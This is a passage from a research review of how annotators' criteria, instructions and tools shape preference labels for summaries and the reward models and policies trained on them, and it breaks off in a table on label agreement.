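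Liu and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct test. They took four annotators who had each judged about 20 examples and tried to predict their coverage ratings. An annotator's own rating without the article was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.40) than the average coverage rating from the other annotators (0.19). If they had all been measuring coverage, the others' ratings should have been a better predictor. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the idea that annotators' own tastes influence their ratings.

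Annotators agreed much more on the fact-checking task because it required much less judgment. The researchers had already split the human-written summary into short facts, and an annotator only had to decide whether each fact was present. This makes coverage easier to check, but someone still has to decide which facts matter. The task also misses invented details, because annotators looked only for facts on the list.

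The task given to annotators could change which model ranked best. In a further comparison with three other models, GPT-3's summaries came first when annotators rated coverage (3.76 out of 5) and last when they looked for facts from the human-written summary. GPT-3 also came first when annotators hadn't seen the article.

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) changed only the wording of the question they asked annotators. Three professional proofreaders ranked three models' summaries of 100 news articles. When asked simply which summary they preferred, they ranked StableLM above GPT-4 on 21% of the articles. When asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, they ranked StableLM first on 76%. GPT-4 beat the third model, FlanT5, whichever question they were asked.

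So a criterion in the question can have a very large effect on choices. But these annotators ranked the summaries before they saw the article, so they couldn't know which details were the main ones. They may have judged by how much detail each summary contained, which is a plausible way to read the question but doesn't test coverage well.

Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether seeing a list of criteria changes the overall scores annotators give. The annotators who had marked the ten errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every error than the scores from people who hadn't seen the list. The researchers conclude that the list primed the annotators who saw it. Part of the increase would have appeared without priming, because people who notice an error will both mark it and lower their score for it. The list made little difference to the models' average scores,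 which moved by at most 0.13 points.

### Teaching people to follow a rule

It is hard to tell whether someone has applied a criterion to a summary when there is no correct answer to compare with. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem with a simple game. A delivery vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then chose between two short paths at a time.

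The researchers tried to make people choose between paths by one of two rules. One rule was to prefer the path that collected more points, and the other was to prefer the path with better decisions, measured by how far each move fell short of the best available move. The rules can lead to different choices, since a path may pick up a coin while taking the vehicle away from its destination.

| What the researchers changed | Choices followed "more points" | Choices followed "better decisions" |
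|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | Clearly more often | Clearly more often |
| Taught the rule, then used the same game | Clearly more often | Clearly more often |
| Taught the rule, then used a different game | Clearly more often | No real change |
| Reworded the question | Slightly more often | No significant change |

People can evidently learn to judge by a stated rule, but the harder rule didn't carry over to a new game. Participants who had learned it reported more trouble focusing and following it, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already tended to judge by the quality of decisions.

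The rewording simply replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, one new question significantly shifted choices towards a different rule from the one the researchers intended. The wording of a criterion can therefore change choices in ways its writer didn't intend.

The reward model didn't always improve when people followed a rule more closely. People who had learned the points rule followed it more closely than people who hadn't, but the reward model trained on their choices led to worse play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, which can leave the underlying values undetermined even when people apply it well. In most other cases, the reward models improved.

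These experiments were small, with about 40 people per condition for the displayed numbers and 9 or 10 for the rest, and a path on a grid is much simpler than a summary. But checking a summary for accuracy resembles applying the harder rule, because each new text takes sustained effort. A rough equivalent of displaying the number would be a tool that marks which statements in a summary the source supports, so that the annotator doesn't have to search for them.

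### Trained, paid and supervised annotators

Much of the evidence against annotators comes from crowd workers with little training. Hosking and colleagues expect that selected, trained and well-motivated annotators would avoid some of the problems they found. In OpenAI's 2020 project, annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which supports this view.

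Agreement among the SummEval experts also rose, from 0.41 to 0.71, after a second round in which they reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see each other's scores during this review, so some of the increase may be conformity, although the researchers urged them to remain critical. They still disagreed most on relevance and coherence.

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports a similar result at Google. The six in-house annotators had at least six months' practice in judging summaries, and they were paid by the day, so they had no reason to hurry. When they picked the best of five summaries, their average agreement was 0.59. It fell to 0.46 when they got a new interface and a harder task, ranking as many of the best summaries as they liked. Over the last 100 annotations it was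 back up to 0.52. The interface and the task changed together, so we can't tell which caused the drop, but long practice evidently didn't prevent it.

All six annotators said the new interface's highlighting tool was useful, but one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest that people may praise a tool to please their employer. Annotators might report, for the same reason, that they check every summary against its source, so recording what they do is safer than asking them.

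Good pay and general skill with language aren't enough to make annotators agree. The proofreaders in the study by Shaib and colleagues earned about $25 to $30 an hour. When they marked which summaries contained factual errors, agreement between pairs was 0.52, 0.25 and 0.13, much lower than the researchers had expected. They suggest that some proofreaders were more tolerant of small errors such as vague wording, or that checking facts was too demanding. The SummEval experts, by contrast, knew the subject and went back over their disagreements.

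Supervisors can also concentrate on disagreement between annotators when the problem is a mistake that most annotators share. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Yet leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't make the reward model more accurate, and leaving out low-confidence choices made it less accurate. This measure of accuracy can't reveal a shared mistake, however.

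Training is also of limited use when the trainers haven't settled how to weigh the criteria. OpenAI told annotators in its instructions that they would pick up the trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website", but the researchers who gave the feedback didn't always agree with each other either.

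## Statistical studies: which criteria the collected choices reflect

Preference labels don't record annotators' reasons, but researchers can look for those reasons in the choices. They measure features of each summary, such as its length or the number of statements the source doesn't support, and estimate which features are associated with a summary being chosen. Hosking and colleagues' regression worked this way, but people had to mark every fault by hand. Later researchers have had language models do the marking, so they can analyse thousands of choices that others collected for another purpose.

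### Factors as players in a league

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 Reddit project. They drew 5,000 pairs at random from the roughly 83,800 in the validation set. Annotators had marked the chosen summary as "definitely" better in about 30% of these pairs and only "possibly" better in about 26%.

The researchers described each summary with labels from a list of 37. Simple programs assigned the labels for length, how much of the post the summary reused, and how many new or complex words it contained. GPT-4 assigned the rest. It answered yes-or-no questions about whether the summary was fluent, whether it was unambiguous, and whether it matched the post's style and purpose. It also split each summary into single facts and checked whether the post supported each fact and whether the fact concerned the post's main subject.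 A summary could then be labeled "no invented facts" or "three or more invented facts", for example.

To rank the factors, the researchers treated them as players in a league. Each factor i has a strength pᵢ, and the chance that it beats factor j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

which is the Bradley-Terry model again, with p in place of exp(r). When an annotator chose one summary over another, every factor of the winner counted as beating every factor of the loser, except that factors found in both cancelled out. One of the published examples is a pair of summaries of a post by an unemployed computer science graduate. After cancelling, one summary has seven factors and the other has eight, so a single choice between them counts as 56 wins.

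The strengths add up to 1 and average about 0.027. Matching the post's purpose had the highest strength, at 0.074. The lowest were three or more invented facts (0.007), three or more facts off the main subject (0.010), two facts off the main subject (0.013), minimal coverage of the post (0.013) and a length in the shortest quarter (0.014). By the formula, matching the purpose would beat three or more invented facts 92% of the time.

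The table sets the ranking beside the order of importance in OpenAI's instructions.

| Criterion, in the order of the instructions | Closest factor | Strength | Rank out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | High coverage of the post | 0.040 | 5 |
| | Nothing off the main subject | 0.038 | 6 |
| Clarity | Unambiguous | 0.059 | 2 |
| | Fluent | 0.043 | 4 |
| Accuracy | No invented facts | 0.038 | 7 |
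| Purpose | Matches the post's purpose | 0.074 | 1 |
| Conciseness | Shortest quarter, in characters | 0.014 | 33 |
| Style | Matches the post's style | 0.050 | 3 |

Clarity ranks about where the instructions put it. Purpose and style rank much higher than the instructions put them, and accuracy ranks lower. Hu and colleagues say the annotators' instructions didn't mention style, but the published instructions list it last.

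The mismatch on conciseness is less serious than it looks, because a short summary isn't necessarily concise. Under OpenAI's instructions, repetition made a summary less concise, but none of the 37 factors measures repetition, so the ranking doesn't show how much annotators minded it.

There is also reason not to read too much into the exact order, since a strong factor may owe its rank to being measured only in clear-cut cases. Summaries are labeled when they match the post's purpose but not when they fail to. "Matches the purpose" therefore counts in a comparison only when the other summary has failed outright, whereas "longest quarter" counts even when the other summary is slightly shorter.

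The 56 wins all come from one choice, so they aren't 56 separate pieces of evidence, either. If the annotator chose the summary with one invented fact because it was fuller, the method still counts the invented fact as beating everything in the other summary. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They tried adding random factors and found that none reached the top or bottom of the ranking. That result is reassuring about noise, but it doesn't address faults that usually accompany a virtue, because those aren't random.

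The researchers don't report how many choices their factors would predict. They also asked GPT-4 to choose between the summaries directly, giving it a two-sentence definition of a good summary and no list of factors. It agreed with the annotators on 72.8% of pairs. Agreement rose from 61% when annotators were least confident to 81% when they were most confident.

### A different ranking for news

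Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on news, using 1,254 pairs built from OpenAI's separate ratings of summary quality. Greater length ranked first among the criteria. Fluency, fourth on Reddit, dropped out of the top ten. Matching the purpose fell to joint fourth, although its strength hardly changed (0.075, compared with 0.074).

OpenAI had told its annotators to put less emphasis on fluency and on matching the article's intent when they judged news summaries. We would expect the drop in fluency if they followed that instruction. The evidence is weak, because the texts changed along with the instructions. News articles mostly share the purpose of informing, and the summaries varied much more in length.

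### People and models, factor by factor

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, used a simpler measure on OpenAI's ratings of Reddit summaries. For each factor they calculated

score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

where C is the number of pairs in which the preferred summary had more of the factor, D the number in which it had less, and T the number of ties. With no ties, a score of 0.6 means that the preferred summary had more of the factor in 80% of pairs.

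The researchers calculated the same scores for language models, both when the models chose between existing summaries and when they wrote their own. In the writing task, the models produced five summaries of each post, meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked which factors increased with the intended score. The table gives the results for people and for GPT-4o.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
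|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the post's purpose | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Matches the post's formality | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Coverage of the post | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Share of facts off the main subject | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Share of facts that are invented | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
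| Fluency | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| New words | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.51 |

Purpose and style (here, formality) again rank highest. The score for invented facts is surprisingly close to zero, since the summary with the larger share of them lost only about 52% of the time. Hu and colleagues had found that several invented facts were among the worst flaws a summary could have. Both results could hold if annotators reject summaries with several invented facts but hardly react to small differences. A single invented fact was in the middle of the earlier ranking, and the later score counts every pair in which the shares differ, however slightly.

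When judging summaries, GPT-4o weighed the ten factors much as people did, putting 41 of the 45 possible pairs of factors in the same order. When it wrote summaries, its order matched people's on only 26 pairs, little better than chance. Gemini 1.5 had the closest match of any model as a writer, at 29 pairs. The models' attempts to write better summaries mostly produced longer ones.

Overall choices can hide this difference. Oh and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of GPT-4o's own summaries for 30 posts. In 72% of pairs, most workers preferred the summary that GPT-4o had meant to be better. In the disagreements the researchers examined, the workers often preferred the shorter, less dense summary. A developer who saw only the 72% might conclude that the model and the workers had the same criteria. The researchers warn that training on such choices could make the models even more verbose.

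They also compared two reward models with the policies trained on them. The reward models' ranking of the factors was closer to people's than the policies' ranking was, and the larger reward model's was closer than the smaller one's. In this case at least, much of the difference between what people preferred and what the policies wrote seems to have arisen after the reward models were trained. But the policies were general-purpose assistants, so the result may not apply to a policy trained only to summarise.

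In a small further test, the researchers added to an AI judge's prompt a sentence about a criterion it had weighed differently from people. They told one judge that coherence was not the main consideration, and its agreement with people rose from 52.9% to 57.8% over 200 pairs, a net gain of about ten choices. Adding a sentence about a criterion that the judge already weighed as people did gained less than one. A second judge improved by only 1.3 points.

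### Finding criteria without a list

Hu, Oh and their colleagues could find only the factors they had thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model propose the factors instead. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a model judges texts by a written list of principles called a constitution. Their method starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

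1. The model sees one pair and the choice, and suggests principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles from all the pairs and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair, saying which text it favours or that it isn't relevant.
4. The researchers keep the principles that get the most choices right, after subtracting those they get wrong.

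An AI judge then uses the short list to predict choices. The researchers first tested the method on 30 artificial pairs built from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it often recovered something close to those rules.

On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons of chatbot answers, the researchers derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as often with a constitution as when simply asked for the better answer. This is weak evidence for the principles, since GPT-4o already tended to agree with the annotators. The researchers therefore repeated the test with every label reversed. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels was 27% without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs for deriving constitutions and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles must therefore have contained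 information about the choices, though they failed to predict more than a third of them.

Findeis and colleagues then used the method to look for undesirable preferences. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 more pairs. Most of these pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people with varied backgrounds. The table shows the share of pairs to which GPT-4o-mini judged each principle relevant, and how often the principle matched the human choice on those pairs.

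| "Prefer the answer that …" | Chatbot Arena: relevant / matched | PRISM: relevant / matched |
|---|---|---|
| is too long | 97% / 57% | 97% / 58% |
| contains redundant information | 13% / 40% | 3% / 35% |
| is too general and vague | 10% / 27% | 23% / 26% |
| uses a numbered list | 46% / 62% | 18% / 72% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 11% / 57% | 31% / 49% |

People tended to choose the longer answer but reject the redundant one, so they weren't choosing on length alone. But redundancy was relevant to only about 650 of the 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs and 225 of the 7,490 PRISM pairs, while length was relevant to nearly all. A reward model trained on these choices would get many more examples of length being rewarded than of redundancy being penalised.

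Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did without suggested principles as well. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent each text by a few active features out of a large set. They then looked for the features that predict people's choices and described those features in words. An account of what seems to be an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives the example "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". In that version, five to ten such features accounted for much of what was predictable in people's choices in each of six datasets.

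Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. If the texts in each pair never differ in redundancy, annotators can seem indifferent to it even if they care about it.

Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. This is their best evidence, because it shows that the choices they had identified affected what a model learned from the data. They also found that predictions improved when each annotator had their own weights on subjective features, as one would expect if annotators apply different criteria.

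### Whether one score is enough

If each summary gets a single score, the odds of choosing A over B and B over C determine the odds of choosing A over C. This rule can be tested, and it follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available.

The rule tends to fail for near-copies, because people compare them on the few details that differ. If two summaries of the library notice are identical except for the closing date, an annotator who checks the date will pick the correct one almost every time. The same error may matter less when the summaries also differ in length, style and selection of facts.

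Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested for this by adding a multiplier:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

If one score is enough, k should be the same for every kind of pair. In 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, k was 1.37 times as large for two versions of the same model as for unrelated models. However, those scores were for whole models, while a reward model scores individual texts.

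The researchers therefore also analysed 177,467 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, covering 21,462 source texts. They set k to 1 for pairs with one human-written and one model-written summary. For two summaries from the same policy, k was 1.17, with a 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.24. At a score gap of 1, this increase in k would raise the chance of choosing the better summary from 73% to 76%.

Further checks weakened the result. The estimate of k was 1.02 in the training data alone and 1.08 in the validation data alone, and both intervals included 1. Among summaries written by models, k was lower for pairs with more similar meanings, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When the researchers simulated choices with a known k, their method's estimates were off by about half the size of the effect they were looking for. They call the test inconclusive.

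There is no clear sign that a single score was unsuited to the choices used to train OpenAI's reward model. But the analysis assumed that all annotators ranked the summaries the same way and differed only in how decisive they were, so it couldn't detect a conflict between those who judge by coverage and those who judge by accuracy.

### Factors that travel together

In Hu and colleagues' data, summaries that matched the post's purpose and style also tended to be fluent, stay on the main subject and contain no invented facts. Their ranking of criteria doesn't hold the other factors constant, so purpose may rank first partly because the summaries that matched it were also accurate. A regression would better separate the criteria's effects, although it can't do so for criteria that always change together.

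Findeis and colleagues note that quite different constitutions, or lists of principles, can explain the same choices equally well. In three of their six runs on AlpacaEval, the constitution included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, yet one of the constitutions also favoured concise ones. They caution that a principle can predict the choices even if no annotator used it.

Labelling errors can make annotators appear to care about one criterion when they were judging by another. Oh and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels for purpose and found 43 correct. In most of the errors they found in the purpose and formality labels, GPT-4o had labelled a summary as not matching the post because its content was inaccurate. If annotators rejected those summaries for being inaccurate, their choices would be counted as evidence that they cared about purpose. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4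 for the same task but don't report how accurate its purpose labels were.

Errors in the accuracy labels would also make accuracy look less important. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when detecting invented facts. If that rate applied independently to each fact, a summary with five true facts would have only a 56% chance of being labelled as free of inventions. Random mistakes like these put accurate and inaccurate summaries under the same label, so the estimated effect of accuracy shrinks even if annotators cared about it a great deal. The estimated effect of length doesn't shrink this way, because a program can count words without error.

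Even perfect labels would describe only the choices annotators made under their instructions. Purpose may rank first because OpenAI told annotators to look for it, or because people who read a request for advice expect the summary to ask for advice too. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same pairs to other annotators whose instructions didn't mention purpose.

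## Training experiments that change the criteria or the labels

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, ran an experiment close to this one, with AI judges instead of people. They collected summaries of 14,000 documents, including news articles, medical papers and transcripts of meetings, from 13 models. AI judges scored the same summaries in four ways, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on each set of scores:

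- Small judge, overall score. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rated each summary from 1 to 5. The prompt asked for "quality" and named no criteria.
- Large judge, overall score. A 70-billion-parameter version did the same with the same prompt.
- Large judge, three scores. The large judge gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, coverage and conciseness, with a definition of each.
- Large judge, detailed checks. The large judge compared every sentence of the summary with the source, then looked for each item on a list of key facts. Accuracy was the share of sentences without an error, coverage the share of key facts in the summary, and conciseness the share of sentences that contained a key fact.

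Where there were three scores, the researchers averaged them. They then paired summaries that scored at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, with summaries of the same document that scored at least 1 point, or 20 percentage points, lower. They trained each version of the model on 92,000 pairs using DPO, so these runs had no separate reward model.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness | Average | Average in human evaluation |
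|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Small judge, overall score | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.787 |
| Large judge, overall score | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| Large judge, three scores | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| Large judge, detailed checks | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.879 |

Naming the three criteria did not change the average, but checking them in detail raised it by 0.073. Even with only 13,000 pairs from the detailed checks, the average was 0.707, well above the average with 92,000 pairs from either kind of coarse score.

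The failure of the three coarse scores is surprising, because they agreed with human ratings better than the overall scores did (a correlation of 0.589, compared with 0.470). Song and colleagues think the cause was the makeup of the training pairs. With three coarse scores, large language models wrote 95% of the chosen summaries, and three older systems wrote 81% of the rejected ones. A model can fit most of those pairs by learning not to write like the older systems, but Llama 3 presumably didn't write like them anyway. With the detailed checks, the older systems wrote 19% of the chosen summaries and only 31% of the rejected ones.

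The detailed checks also gave the judge information that the other judges lacked. The key facts came from human-written summaries of the same documents, so they showed what a person had thought important. This extra information can't easily explain the gain in accuracy, which doesn't depend on the key facts.

To apply the detailed checks to the library notice, suppose its key facts are the closing date, the six-week estimate, the return of books to Park Road and the absence of late fees. Summary A has an error in one of its two sentences (50%), covers three of the four facts (75%) and has a key fact in each sentence (100%), for an average of 75%. Summary B scores 100%, 50% and 100% on the same checks, for an average of 83%. B scores higher, but the gap is less than 20 points, so the method would leave the pair out of the training data. It will often exclude pairs in which one summary is more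 accurate and the other covers more key facts.

### When the test resembles the labels

The automatic evaluation somewhat favoured the detailed checks, because it used the same measures and family of judge that had produced their labels. With GPT-4o as the judge instead, the detailed checks' lead over the best coarse version shrank from 0.073 to 0.051.

The human evaluation covered 70 documents, with three annotators on each task, and gave a lead of 0.059, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one AI judge. But the annotators applied the same definitions as the AI judge when they marked sentences for errors and matched them to key facts, and those definitions have quirks too. For example, the conciseness score is based on sentences rather than words, so a rambling sentence with one key fact gets full marks.

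The researchers didn't ask people which summary they preferred overall. They compared the summaries with human-written ones using ROUGE, and the versions scored nearly the same. On ROUGE's count of shared single words, the version using the large judge's overall scores did slightly better than the one using its detailed checks (0.480 and 0.474). ROUGE is a weak measure of quality, so this is only weak evidence against the gain. The gain is well supported for accuracy, coverage and conciseness as the researchers defined them, but less well supported for which summaries readers would choose.

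### One criterion at a time

Song and colleagues also trained models on labels from just one of the three detailed scores. The table shows the change from the original model in brackets. The paper does not report averages for the single-criterion runs, so these were calculated from its figures.

| Criterion used for the labels | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.942 (+0.078) | 0.577 (−0.006) | 0.686 (+0.236) | 0.735 |
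| Coverage | 0.846 (−0.018) | 0.640 (+0.057) | 0.438 (−0.012) | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 (+0.013) | 0.493 (−0.090) | 0.892 (+0.442) | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.931 (+0.067) | 0.614 (+0.031) | 0.659 (+0.209) | 0.735 |

Each model did best on the criterion it was trained for. Training only for conciseness caused the largest drop, lowering coverage by 0.090. Training for coverage slightly reduced both accuracy and conciseness.

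These losses are much smaller than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, where every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Accuracy fell by 0.018 when the labels rewarded only coverage, and rose slightly when they rewarded only conciseness. The main harm from leaving accuracy out was missing the 0.067 gain that occurred when it was one of the three criteria. These short training runs stopped well before the limit that the theory assumes.

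Training on conciseness alone produced a higher score on the researchers' average than training on all three criteria together. Conciseness had the lowest score at the start and so the most room to rise, which means it can dominate an equally weighted average. A developer who looked only at the average would pick the wrong model for most purposes, because the model trained on conciseness covered only 49% of the key facts, compared with 61% for the model trained on all three.

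The same detailed labels also had very different effects under different training methods:

| Training method | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |
| KTO, which learns from single summaries marked good or bad | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 |
| Imitation of the highest-scoring summary | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.842 | 0.558 | 0.426 |

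KTO made the summaries more concise but less accurate, although the labels weighted the two criteria equally. Reinforcement learning with a reward model made the summaries worse on all three criteria. The researchers blame the reward model, which they built from the small Llama 3. Its scores correlated at only 0.781 with the large judge's. This was a single attempt with different training settings, and Stiennon and colleagues had much better results from reinforcement learning. Still, it is a clear case where the labels were good but the reward model trained on them scored summaries poorly.

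### Separate reward models for separate criteria

In an earlier project, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) kept the criteria separate throughout training. The task was to answer questions from supplied passages. The answers were about 65 words long, so the task is close to summarising the passages for a reader with a particular need.

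Annotators marked the errors in each answer instead of comparing answers. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and answers that left out information. The researchers trained one reward model on each type of error and combined the three:

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness − KL penalty

The policy received a relevance reward after each clause or so, a factuality reward after each sentence, and a completeness reward at the end. For comparison, the same annotators also did the usual task of choosing the better of two answers. Marking errors and choosing between answers each took about six minutes per question. Annotators agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better.

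The policy trained on the three rewards made fewer errors of every type than one trained on overall preferences, according to both human and automatic evaluation. Separating the criteria may not fully explain the improvement, because the separate rewards also indicated where the errors were. Locating errors helped a lot in another experiment, where Wu and colleagues used only one criterion, toxicity, and the same automatic scorer throughout. Toxicity was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one score at the end of the text, and 0.081 after training with a score for every sentence.

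Changing the three weights during training produced distinct kinds of answer, which the researchers present as a way to suit different users. They also found trade-offs between the reward models. In the library example, a larger w₃ favours summary A and a larger w₂ favours B. OpenAI had left each annotator to decide how to weigh the criteria, whereas with separate reward models the developers set the weights and can change them without collecting new labels.

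The annotators only had to check facts in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant. Even separate criteria therefore weren't fully independent, because an irrelevant falsehood counted against relevance but not factuality.

### Longer prompts for AI judges

An AI judge's instructions are easy to change, so researchers can test the wording of criteria more directly than they can with people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested a short prompt and a detailed one on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. The short prompt asked only which summary was better. The detailed one defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as OpenAI had for its human evaluators.

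On a few thousand pairs where people were confident in their choice, the judge agreed with them 76.1% of the time with the short prompt and 77.4% with the detailed one. Asking the judge to reason before choosing helped about as much as using the detailed prompt (77.5% with the short prompt), and combining reasoning with the detailed prompt raised agreement to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt cut agreement to 69.8%.

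The researchers then trained two policies, one on labels from the short prompt and one on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. That is a noticeable effect for a 1.9-point difference in agreement, but the labels differed in both the criteria and the reasoning, so we can't tell which mattered.

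The reward model used to train the better policy predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, fewer than the 77.9% predicted by the one trained on short-prompt labels. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that, for relevance, factuality and completeness, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. A change in criteria may therefore improve the summaries even if it lowers the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices.

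Lee and colleagues noticed that a few summaries from their AI-trained policy ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. In their detailed prompt, they had told the judge that a summary with good coverage should match the purpose of the post, "e.g. to ask for advice". A criterion about purpose may have caused both this error and the added "What should I do?" that Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward model favoured, but the evidence is only a handful of examples.

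Another of their experiments used no named criteria. A small judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, with only the words "awful" and "perfect" as guidance, and the policy learned directly from those ratings. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge's comparisons. The benefit of removing the reward model seems to have outweighed any harm from removing the definitions.

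### Checklists that made things worse

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tried six sets of instructions for AI judges on general chatbot requests. They used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, then tested it on five benchmarks of conversation, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They repeated the experiment with a second judge, Qwen, and again with a different collection of requests. A few of the published averages don't match their component scores, so the table gives averages recalculated from the five benchmark scores. The model scored 34.0 before training.

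| Instructions to the judge | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge | Different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | 43.5 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Score two answers side by side | 41.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, with a description of the scale | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, after listing pros and cons | 41.8 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| Two answers, with both of these | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
| Two answers, after answering a checklist of questions | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.5 |

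The simplest instructions did best every time and the checklist did worst. He and colleagues conclude that complex guidelines interfere with a judge's own sense of quality. The results for the general guidelines are too mixed to show much either way. Those guidelines also contained no criteria in the sense used here, only descriptions of the scale, such as 8 or 9 for an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects".

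A small model wrote the checklist's criteria separately for each request. One checklist, for a request to summarise the main ideas of a marketing book, has questions about whether the bullet points are concise, cover the essentials and convey the key points accurately. The request didn't include the book's text, so the judge had nothing to check accuracy against.

This may be why detailed criteria helped in Song and colleagues' experiment and hurt in *AIR*. The judge in the first experiment had the source document and a list of facts that a person had considered important, while the judge in *AIR* had only questions from a much smaller model. The tasks also differed, and a checklist that suits summaries may be of little use for mathematics and code. The results are evidence against the assumption that a longer list of criteria is always better.

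### Guidelines and tools for human annotators

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) varied the resources available to human annotators and tested the resulting reward models on a set of benchmarks. The data covered many tasks, not just summaries. A reward model trained on the starting data scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 (+0.4) |
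| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 (+1.1) |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants for checking | 74.2 (+3.2) |

The guidelines added 0.7 points to the gain, and the full protocol added another 2.1. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition so that they couldn't reuse their earlier answers. Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the effect of the guidelines is barely distinguishable from a difference in the data. The effect of the full protocol is clearly larger than the difference between the sets.

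The protocol required annotators to use a search engine when a choice depended on facts, and to have an AI assistant run the code when it depended on whether code worked. These requirements specify how to apply a criterion rather than state one. But the experiment measured only reward models, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn that a high score on a single benchmark may not carry over to a trained policy.

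### Keeping some labels and dropping others

Developers can also change what a reward model learns by selecting among existing labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used OpenAI comparisons that more than one person had judged. For example, all 22 annotators chose the same summary in one pair but split 11 to 11 on another. Gooding and Mansoor assembled four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The table gives the correlations between the models' scores and the SummEval experts' ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

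| Comparisons used in training | Coherence | Consistency (accuracy) | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
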